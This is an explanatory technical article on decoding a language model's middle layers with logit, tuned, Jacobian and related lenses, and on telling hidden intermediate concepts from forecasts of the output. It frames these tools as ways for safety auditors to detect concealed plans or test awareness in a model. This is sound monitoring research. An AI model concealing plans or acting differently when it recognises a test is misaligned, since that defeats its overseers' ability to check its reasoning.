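# Telling a language model's internal representations apart from its upcoming output when decoding middle layers

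## What a middle-layer readout shows, and why it may only forecast the output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It computes these probabilities through dozens of layers of arithmetic, which produce long lists of numbers along the way. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, has several tools that turn those numbers into words.

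Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) decoded the model's middle layers on this prompt and found the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They interpret it as a step in the model's silent reasoning. But a language model learns mostly by predicting text, so its middle layers may hold little besides early drafts of its output. "Spider" may be a draft of some later word, or a by-product of the "8" already forming.

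Safety auditors need to know what a decoded word represents, because they hope to use these tools to find concealed plans, or signs that a model has recognised a test, that never appear in its text. A word that only forecasts the output gives them little they couldn't learn from the output itself, and a word that is only associated with the topic can cause a false alarm. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), interpretability researcher Neel Nanda expects many false positives and considers the tool more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

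### From text to numbers and back

A model's input and output both consist of tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model swaps each token for a vector, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers, and from then on it keeps one such vector at every token position. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

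h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

and leave out some rescaling steps. Attn is attention, which brings in information from other positions (only earlier ones, in a model that writes from left to right). MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at its own position and often does the recall of facts. The symbol h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its share. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far.

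After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but the answer to the spider prompt comes from the last one, "is", where "8" gets the highest probability.

In the main phase of training, the model reads enormous amounts of existing text. At each position, the training procedure nudges the model's weights to lower −log p(x_{t+1} | x_1 … x_t), which means giving more probability to the token that came next. This objective has no term for concepts, such as spiders, or for steps of reasoning.

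### Turning a middle layer into words

A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final layer's vector. But a middle-layer vector has the same length, so a researcher can multiply it by the same matrix. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this to GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named the method the logit lens. The result is a readout, which is a ranked list of tokens for one layer and one position.

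A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the logit lens would then produce gibberish. In Nostalgebraist's explanation, the lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates consistent between layers.

On GPT-2, the readouts looked like successive guesses at the next token. In a sentence that called GPT-3 "an autoregressive language model", an early guess after "aut" was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on "oregressive". In most cases, the model's final top guess already ranked high by the middle of the network. Nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", converting the input into a guess at the output almost at once and then refining that guess. If GPT did only this, every middle-layer readout would be output anticipation, meaning that it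 would show what the model is about to produce.

*interpreting GPT* also has an example that does not fit the idea well. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word rises in the readout at that position only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the word in some form that the lens did not detect. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such tools to non-experts, concludes more generally that the logit lens reveals information present at a layer, not what the model will output or what it uses. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer do so at later layers. Barez and colleagues likewise treat decoded tokens as, at most, information that someone could recover from the vector.

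The "spider" readout came from a newer decoder, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which scores a middle-layer vector by its average effect on present and later outputs. It finds sensible words at depths where the logit lens gives noise, but it is still unclear whether those words show what the model is representing internally or only forecast its output.

### Why a next-token predictor would hold anything else

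One position earlier in the spider prompt, at "webs", the next token is "is". The concept of a spider hardly helps to predict that token, but it helps a great deal one step later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal into three routes by which such a feature can arise. In direct learning, the error on the immediate next token shapes the feature. In pre-caching, the error at a later position flows back through attention and trains the earlier position to prepare information for later use. In circuit sharing, a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others, because the model applies the same weights at every position.

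This was tested on a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next. The network still represented them, but less reliably than the squares that did. According to its training statistics, the difference arose because those squares lacked a direct training signal. So next-token training favours content about the next token but doesn't exclude other content.

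Nanda reaches a similar conclusion from the architecture. Current models can solve two- and three-step problems in a single pass through their layers, without writing out the steps. The result of each step must exist somewhere within that pass, and each layer passes information to the next only through the residual stream. This is a good argument that the residual stream contains intermediate results, but it gives no way to identify which decoded words are those results.

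### What a decoded word can be

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate a limitation of their lens with a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", three words that could have quite different origins.

"Legs" repeats a word from the prompt, so its presence in a middle layer is not evidence that the model has worked anything out.

"Eight" is a forecast of the next token even though the model writes the digit instead of the word, because both give the same answer. Plurals, capitalised forms and translations can likewise forecast a token without matching it exactly.

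A forecast of a later token is harder to detect. If the model continued after the "8" with "because spiders are arachnids", the "spider" in its middle layers might be an early trace of that clause. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found such traces in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. Using a single middle-layer vector, they could match the model's own predictions for tokens beyond the next one with more than 48% accuracy at some layers.

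Researchers disagree about whether the model prepares these traces. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish pre-caching, in which a model computes features for later tokens, from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the next token that happen to predict later ones as well. Their results pointed to breadcrumbs in models the size of GPT-2, but pre-caching was no longer negligible in larger models. Rofin and colleagues later studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. They found that the features with the most influence on later positions contributed less to predicting upcoming tokens than the features that served the next token, which they count as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task matters too. The computation before an output carried information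 about only the next few tokens when the model generated strings from an artificial grammar, but about much more distant tokens when it had to find a path. The dispute is secondary for someone reading a decoded word, since both pre-caching and breadcrumbs put the word in the layer before it appears in the text.

An intermediate is a concept that the model must work out to reach its answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" would be the intermediate. In questions like this, which chain two facts together, researchers also call it the bridge. Calling a word an intermediate implies that the model uses the concept to reach its answer, which a ranked list of tokens cannot establish.

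A word may also appear in the readout through mere association. Spiders, webs and the number eight often occur together in text, so one may bring up another without any reasoning step between them. When Gurnee and colleagues gave their model a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" after just "shark". Nanda's explanation for this kind of result is that, given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches his name, before the rest of the sentence determines which are relevant. It retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago" but uses only "basketball".

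Nanda also raises a subtler version, with the example of the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities and get Paris directly, without first identifying the country as France. "France" would then appear in the readout because it resembles the partly formed answer. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain the Anthropic results, but some prompts in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, did seem to fit this explanation.

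One word can also be several of these at once. "Spider" could be both the concept the model uses to get "8" and a word it is about to write in the next clause.

### Three strengths of output anticipation

Sceptics are right that whatever a lens finds is something the model could output, since every lens expresses its results in the model's output vocabulary. But this objection treats claims of very different strength as if they were the same.

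The strongest alternative explanation for a word in the readout is that the model is about to output it as its next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the readout in the last layers was "edly", the rest of the word.

A weaker claim is that a word in the readout will appear later in the same answer. When the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the readout at the start of the second line contained "fight", and the model ended that line with "fight".

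The weakest claim is that the model would produce the word if asked a suitable question. While the model copied the sentence about the painting, the top word across a range of middle layers was "orange", although copying the sentence did not require that word. The J-lens targets this sort of content, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the research, describes as what the model "could talk about, if asked". The lens averages over many prompts so that, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the top tokens describe what a vector disposes the model to say across contexts rather than what it happens to say in one of them.

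A representation can be internal even if the model could report it when asked, because the model may never be asked. Someone adding up a bill in their head could tell you the digit they are carrying if you interrupted them, but that digit isn't part of their next sentence. In a comparable experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and they added the lens direction for "lightning" while it read that message. The model named lightning at the point in its reply where the report was due, and not before.

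In the spider case, the model outputs "8", but if it would answer "spider" when asked which animal the prompt meant, the concept is sayable in that sense. The model may have used the concept to reach "8", or the concept may have been present but unused, like "Chicago". Sayability therefore shouldn't count for or against a claim of hidden reasoning. The explanations that compete with hidden reasoning are the two stronger kinds of anticipation.

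The boundary between internal content and upcoming output is blurry. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they used statistics to locate the depth where one gives way to the other, somewhat after the fact, and that they have no principled definition to separate the two. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear in the middle layers.

### Four conditions for a hidden thought

A claim that a decoded word is a hidden thought should meet four conditions.

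1. The word is absent from the output. If "spider" appears anywhere in the model's answer, the readout may simply have forecast it.
2. Neither the output nor the text of the prompt explains the word. "Eight" passes the test of absence and fails here, because it restates the "8". "Legs" fails because the prompt supplies it.
3. The word changes with the intermediate when the output stays the same. The atomic number of the gas that fires need in order to burn is also 8. If the middle layers give "oxygen" for that prompt and "spider" for the one about webs, the shared answer cannot account for the difference.
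4. Altering the word's representation changes the answer by way of later computation. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5 does turn the "8" into a "6", but the route matters: if the direction for "spider" already had some "8" mixed into it, the edit would be changing the answer directly, with no step from animal to legs.

A word that meets the third condition may still reflect only an association, since fire brings oxygen to mind much as webs bring spiders to mind. Only the fourth condition addresses this possibility. Anthropic compares a word that fails the fourth condition to a scoreboard, which follows the game but has no effect on it.

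A word can fail the first condition and still affect the computation. For example, the planned rhyme "fight" may well shape the words that lead up to it. But it isn't hidden, because it is a plan for output that the reader will soon see.

The conditions apply to words that a decoder has found, and they don't justify drawing conclusions from a word's absence. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage that called for the past tense, the model's prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens readout. It appeared once they asked when the events took place.

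## Choosing a decoder: how much of the output each lens builds in

A lens needs some substitute for the layers between the middle layer it decodes and the unembedding. One obvious substitute is a map trained to predict the model's output, but this lens will tend to show the output whatever else the layer contains.

### Three lenses in one formula

Write h_{ℓ,t} for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, L for the last layer and W_U for the unembedding. The three main lenses all have the form

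readout(h_{ℓ,t}) = softmax(W_U · norm(M_ℓ h_{ℓ,t} + c_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding, M_ℓ is a matrix, and c_ℓ is a vector that is the same for every input. The lenses differ only in M_ℓ and c_ℓ.

The logit lens sets M_ℓ to the identity matrix and c_ℓ to zero, so it leaves the vector unchanged and needs no fitting. But it assumes that the middle layers already use the last layer's coordinates. The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails on some other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

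Their repair, the tuned lens, has a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer. The language model stays frozen while training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

E[ KL( p_{L,t} ‖ readout(h_{ℓ,t}) ) ]

where p_{L,t} is the next-token distribution that the model computes at that position, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly the readout approximates it. So the training target of the tuned lens is the model's own output. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

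The J-lens sets c_ℓ to zero and uses the matrix

J_ℓ = E_{t, t′≥t, prompt}[ ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ]

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives how much the i-th number of the final-layer vector at position t′ changes per tiny change in the j-th number of the middle-layer vector at position t. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. In their tests, a lens built from only ten sequences still beat the other two lenses. In practice they stop one layer short of the end, because the last layer can add noise to the readouts. This procedure never compares the readout with the model's predictions.

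Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens direction for one vocabulary token, the direction in the residual stream that, on average, most raises that token's score. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) includes the fixed gains γ of the final rescaling, so its lens directions are the rows of W_U diag(γ) J_ℓ.

Choosing a decoder also means choosing the text to fit it on. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese indicate different languages for the same vector, so there is reason for caution when a readout seems to show what language a model works in.

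### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a two-hop question whose intermediate step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". From lower to higher layers, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but in lower layers it gives fragments like "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward.

This follows from its training target. Suppose a middle-layer vector carries one signal for Mars and another for colours. If such vectors mostly occur just before "red" in the training text, the loss falls when A_ℓ turns them into a high score for "red". A high score for "Mars" would raise the loss, because the model isn't about to output "Mars". A tuned lens can therefore learn the step from Mars to red itself and print the answer before the model has computed it. "Mars" still appeared in its readout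 at some layers, but below the predicted answer.

The problem is worse in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens's learned matrix is close to the identity there, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b_ℓ. Because b_ℓ is the same for every prompt, it improves the predictions without using any information from the input.

For a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediates. They scored each lens by pass@k, the share of intermediates that appear in its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger on multilingual, arithmetic, poetry and misspelling prompts. The tuned lens trailed both, and it recovered almost none of the intermediates in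 the evocative passages and the poetry. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favors the next token would not reveal the intermediate.

### What the averaging is for

A Jacobian from a single prompt would have a similar fault. In the question about the planet's colour, strengthening the "Mars" representation a little makes "red" more likely, so the derivative partly reflects the answer. In another text, the same change might make "orbit" or "rover" more likely. If the J-lens works as intended, the change also makes the model a little more likely to output "Mars" at some point in most of these contexts. Averaging the Jacobians across prompts preserves this shared effect and reduces the effects specific to each prompt.

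The average includes later positions because a model often represents a concept some time before outputting it. A lens restricted to the current position would favour concepts that influence the next token.

Nanda explains the difference between the J-lens and the tuned lens as one between derivatives and regression. The tuned lens uses regression to predict what the final layer will probably contain, given that the model is now thinking about basketball. That prediction includes everything that usually accompanies basketball and everything that later layers usually derive from it. The J-lens uses derivatives to estimate what the model would be more likely to say if it thought about basketball very slightly more. In Nanda's account, such a small change can't set off new processing in later layers, so the readout is closer to the vector's present contents.

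### The Stein identity

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, by Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues (August 2026), raises a mathematical difficulty with this by proving that the two methods coincide under certain conditions.

Let h be the middle-layer vector, with probability density p, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let f(h) be the average of the present and later final-layer vectors. The best linear prediction of f(h) from h, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

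W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

Now take the average derivative of one component f_i with respect to one coordinate h_j and integrate by parts:

E[∂f_i/∂h_j] = ∫ (∂f_i/∂h_j) p dh = −∫ f_i (∂p/∂h_j) dh = −E[ f_i · ∂log p/∂h_j ]

The boundary terms vanish as long as f doesn't grow too fast. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, then the gradient of log p is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this for all components at once gives

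E[J_f(h)] = E[ f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

The average Jacobian then equals the regression slope exactly, by a version of Stein's lemma (Stein, 1981).

A one-dimensional example shows that Nanda's argument can't rest on the smallness of the nudge alone. Let h be a standard normal variable and let f(h) = max(h, 0). The derivative is 0 when h is negative and 1 when h is positive, and an infinitesimal nudge never crosses the kink at zero. Yet the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both one half, because averaging over many inputs includes the nonlinearity that each single derivative misses.

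It does better where the theorem's conditions fail. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer activations are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap this creates between the two slopes, and they add a separate error for curvature, which no linear map can reproduce. When they measured both errors on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. The J-lens is therefore closest to a regression in the late layers and furthest from one in the early layers. Yan and colleagues call this departure a bias and blame it for the noisy early readouts. On Nanda's view, some departure from regression is the reason to use Jacobians.

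The theorem also treats the final vector as a function of h alone, although attention brings in information from other positions. Suppose the output is a·h + b·c, where c is something at an earlier position that tends to occur together with h. The derivative with respect to h is a, but the regression slope is a + b·Cov(c, h)/Var(h), which includes part of c's effect. If h represents basketball and c represents Chicago, a regression lens will attribute some of Chicago's effects to basketball. This is the stronger argument for Nanda's position because it holds even if both variables are Gaussian.

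Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both gaps in their own use of Stein's lemma, which is to justify a relative of the J-lens called the template lens. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up in it as "black". For the template lens, Claude writes passages that break off just before a given word w. The researchers average the model's activations at those endpoints to get μ_w and compute the direction

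t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This lens reads "blackmail" directly. But its examples are all moments at which the model is about to say the word, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

It is still unclear whether regression itself is a bad way to read a middle layer. The tuned lens predicts the next-token distribution at one position, whereas W* predicts an average over the present and later positions, so we can't infer from the tuned lens's poor results that W* would also do poorly. Yan and colleagues tested only versions of the J-lens on intermediates.

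### Next-token effects and long-range effects

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account of what survives the averaging. For any direction v of unit length, the size of the lens's response splits exactly into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average strength of the effect on later final-layer vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady that effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A document's topic has a steady effect, while the effects of word type, such as noun or verb, largely cancel because word type changes from token to token. In four open models, J-lens directions were consistently steadier than random directions on both measures.

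This explains how the averaging can weaken next-token content. The averaging also mostly cancels out representations whose effects depend heavily on context, so the lens can miss them. It doesn't filter out a word planned for later in the answer, because that word's influence may be quite steady until the model outputs it.

Yan and colleagues examined the same average position by position. They define the energy of a pair of positions as

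E_ℓ(t, t′) = ‖∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}‖²

and find that a small minority of pairs holds most of it. Some of these pairs lie on or near the diagonal, where t′ is close to t, and reflect the next token or so. Others involve particular positions that influence many later ones or draw on many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call the two patterns short horizons and sparse concepts, and regard the remaining pairs as noise.

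To test this, they refitted the lens for Qwen3-8B with only the highest-energy pairs. They measured concept recall by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate was among the top ten tokens. The ordinary J-lens averaged 18.7. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average to 22.1, and keeping the top 10% raised it to 22.0, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. The gain came mostly from multilingual, arithmetic and misspelling prompts. On two-hop questions, the closest match to hidden reasoning, recall fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4 at the 20% setting. The filtered lens also settled on the next token a little earlier, so the filter strengthened forecasts as well as concepts.

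Yan and colleagues then tried to separate the two patterns by removing the diagonal, which should have taken out the forecasts and left the concepts. Forecasting weakened by only about a third, and concept recall also dropped, to 15.0. A lens built from the diagonal alone still reached 17.1. They conclude that the two abilities are more tightly coupled than the energy maps suggest. The two-hop questions were an exception. Without the diagonal, recall held at 16.8 while forecasting weakened, and with the diagonal alone, recall fell to 13.3.

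That exception agrees with Nanda's reading of Anthropic's ablations, which include lenses fitted only on effects at the current position. Nanda thinks these lenses are only mildly better than the logit lens, and that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including future tokens. Gurnee and colleagues, however, describe the results as fairly consistent across the variants. If Nanda is right, the J-lens is less dominated by the next token partly because it picks up more of what the model may say later, so its users have to rule out those later words separately.

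### Why next-token accuracy is the wrong score

A lens with the highest possible next-token accuracy would output the model's final prediction at every layer, so it would be useless for finding anything else. On Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens matches the model's next-token distribution best at every depth, because it is trained to do so. The J-lens matches it worst but finds the most intermediates, and Gurnee and colleagues call the poor match "a feature rather than a defect".

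*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an independent test on two small versions of GPT-2, shows how the score can mislead. It compares the J-lens with the logit lens by how highly each ranks the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one, and it did better at the remaining layer by only one rank. The code was probably not at fault, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J_ℓ, and its derivatives agreed with direct measurements. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little.

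On GPT-2, the J-lens does worse at next-token prediction, as Gurnee and colleagues also found on Sonnet 4.5. But the GPT-2 test doesn't check for intermediates, so it can't show that the J-lens fails to find them.

In one of its side experiments, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this trimmed lens produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a decent guess at what comes next, so a lens can score well without reading anything from the layer.

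The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, by eight to nine nats on the smaller model, a factor of several thousand in probability. This result is harder to dismiss, because later tokens are supposed to be the J-lens's strength. Still, the J-lens estimates what a vector disposes the model to say across many contexts, which needn't be a good forecast of the next five tokens in one of them. GPT-2 may also be a poor choice for this test. The logit lens works unusually well on it, and it dates from 2019, whereas *small models have a global workspace* attributes J-lens-readable content in small models to modern pretraining rather than size.

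### Newer lenses and a better test

A better score counts intermediates, and by that measure the R-lens improves on the J-lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* keeps the averaging but computes the derivatives differently. The computation runs backwards from the last layer, and errors may build up on the way to the early layers. The R-lens therefore uses three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing an output back to its causes. It treats the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant, does the same for the nonlinear part of each activation function, and splits credit evenly where two signals multiply. The model's forward computation stays the same.

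The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, and the J-lens does so by layer 14. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's directions for the intermediate answer from the residual stream reduced accuracy on two-hop questions more than removing the J-lens's directions did.

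But earlier detection doesn't by itself separate thought from output. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens finds "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20, but "basketball" is the answer the model is expected to give a few tokens later. The poetry prompts have the same weakness. After a line ending in "fog", a lens succeeds if it finds the rhyme "dog", which the model is likely to write at the end of the next line.

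Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine the R-lens's rules with a refined form of averaging. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits one Jacobian per cluster and learns weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. In preliminary results, it finds intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Yan and colleagues' filter also improves the lens by discarding part of the average.

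*WorkspaceBench* measures how well a tool can read the intermediate variables of a single pass through the model. It has 3,356 questions in 27 families, on topics that include safety and logical reasoning. This measure is a much better basis for choosing a lens than next-token accuracy, as long as the variables don't appear in the answer that follows.

### Does a lens built from reports find only reports?

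Erik Hoel, who studies theories of consciousness, has a more basic objection. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Hoel argues that the J-lens works backwards from a model's output, so it amounts to a measure of reportability, and finding that its contents are reportable is no discovery. Hoel calls this strict dependency: a theory's predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source, so the evidence can never contradict the predictions. In support, Hoel notes that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model would output, captures much of the same structure, and points to Anthropic's admittedly post hoc boundary between the middle layers and the last ones.

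Hoel mainly objects to the comparison with theories of consciousness, but part of the objection applies to any lens. A lens won't show content that has no route to the vocabulary, so it can't establish that all of a model's hidden reasoning can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues give an example of such content. When a model writes lines of a fixed width, it tracks how many characters it has used and breaks the line accordingly, but the count doesn't pass through the J-lens directions. The count appears in those directions only when a task calls for it.

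The same example is evidence against the stronger form of the objection. If a model can use information that the lens doesn't show, then whether a given computation uses the lens directions has to be tested. Because of how the J-lens is built, strengthening its "Mars" direction will probably make the model more likely to say "Mars". That doesn't guarantee that "Mars" will appear before "red" in a question that never mentions the planet, or that removing the direction will affect the answer. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

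### Which decoder for which question

For some purposes, researchers want a forecast of the output. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how a vector influences what the model says and also supplies directions for interventions. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains many more variants.

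| Question | Decoder | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How early can the model's next token be predicted? | Tuned lens | It may infer the answer before the model has computed it |
| What can a quick look at the later layers reveal, without any fitting? | Logit lens | Noise in earlier layers, and in some models throughout |
| Which intermediates are present in the middle layers? | J-lens, or J++ lens where available | Words from later in the answer, and mere associations |
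| How early does a concept appear? | R-lens | An early word may still be the coming answer |
| Is a concept present whose name spans several tokens? | Template lens | Its examples all come from moments just before the model says the word |
| Which direction should an intervention change? | J-lens or R-lens | The direction may contain some of the answer |
| What does the activation contain, in whole sentences? | Text decoder | The decoder may add content of its own |

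## Finding the layers where the readout turns into the output

One prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tells Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". While the model counts to five, the J-lens readout in the middle layers contains "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the next token replaces these words.

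A word decoded from those last layers is poor evidence of a hidden thought, whichever lens is used. Before interpreting a readout, researchers therefore need to find the layers where it turns into the output. They can do this with a convergence study, which compares the readout at every layer with the model's final prediction.

### Agreement and divergence

The procedure is simple. Run the model on a few hundred passages of ordinary text, save the residual stream at every layer and position, and decode each saved vector. Write p for the model's final next-token distribution at a position and q_ℓ for the readout at layer ℓ. Then compute two numbers for each layer:

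- Top-k agreement is the share of positions where the most probable token in p is among the k highest-ranked tokens in q_ℓ.
- Divergence is the average over positions of KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) log₂( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) ), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Its unit is the bit, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Plot both against depth and mark the layers between which agreement jumps or divergence drops.

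The agreement and divergence curves don't have to move together, because top-1 agreement can level off while the top token's probability is still rising. Suppose the model's final output gives "8" a probability of 0.9, and the readout at some layer gives it 0.3, still higher than any other token. Top-1 agreement already counts this as a match. But if the other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions in both distributions, the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.7), or about 1.15 bits.

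Errors in the lens can also raise the divergence. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's readouts over a large body of text and compared the result with the average final prediction. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits. So a high divergence in the middle layers may only mean that the lens is consistently biased toward certain tokens.

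The depth that the curves identify also depends on the lens. J-lens curves show where the J-lens readout turns into the output, while tuned-lens curves show how early a linear map can predict the output from the residual stream. A J-lens readout can therefore show no sign of the output at a layer where a tuned lens can already predict it.

Averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) counted the layers from where the correct token first ranks top to where it stays top. For questions about several documents, the average gap was largest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. A gradually rising agreement curve may therefore reflect slow convergence on every prompt or sudden jumps at different layers on different prompts.

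### Smooth convergence and early guesses

The first studies of this kind suggested that readouts moved steadily towards the output. In 2020, the logit lens showed GPT-2's readouts converging on the final answer with few reversals. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues described a similar trajectory using the tuned lens, with each layer's readout predicting the text somewhat better than the one before.

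But the shape of the curve depended on the lens. On one passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible ones earlier. On BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Agreement with the output is low in such layers, but the readout only repeats a token from the prompt.

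Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models and found that early readouts consist largely of common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lack of context at early layers, which makes a common word the best prediction.

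Part of the effect could come from the tuned lens itself, which probably also guesses common tokens when a vector carries little information. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens to check that the guesses reflect what the early layers contain. Whatever their origin, such guesses will sometimes match the final prediction by chance. A convergence study can correct for this by shuffling the final predictions among positions and counting only the agreement above the level found with the shuffled predictions.

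The layer where the readout turns into the output also depends on what the model is about to write. Function words and punctuation reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the others. A boundary measured on ordinary text averages over these cases, so it may be too early or too late for the position where a researcher wants to look for a hidden step.

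### The band in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the Anthropic study of July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues combined top-k agreement with four other measures, all computed from the J-lens.

Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens stand out in a readout. For vocabulary scores s with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is E[(s − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3. It is zero when the scores follow a normal distribution.

Persistence measures how often the top token at one position is also the top token a few positions later, compared with shuffled positions. A topic can stay the same for many tokens, whereas a next-token forecast usually changes at every step.

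Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the lens directions. When it is low, the directions for different words lie mostly in a small subspace.

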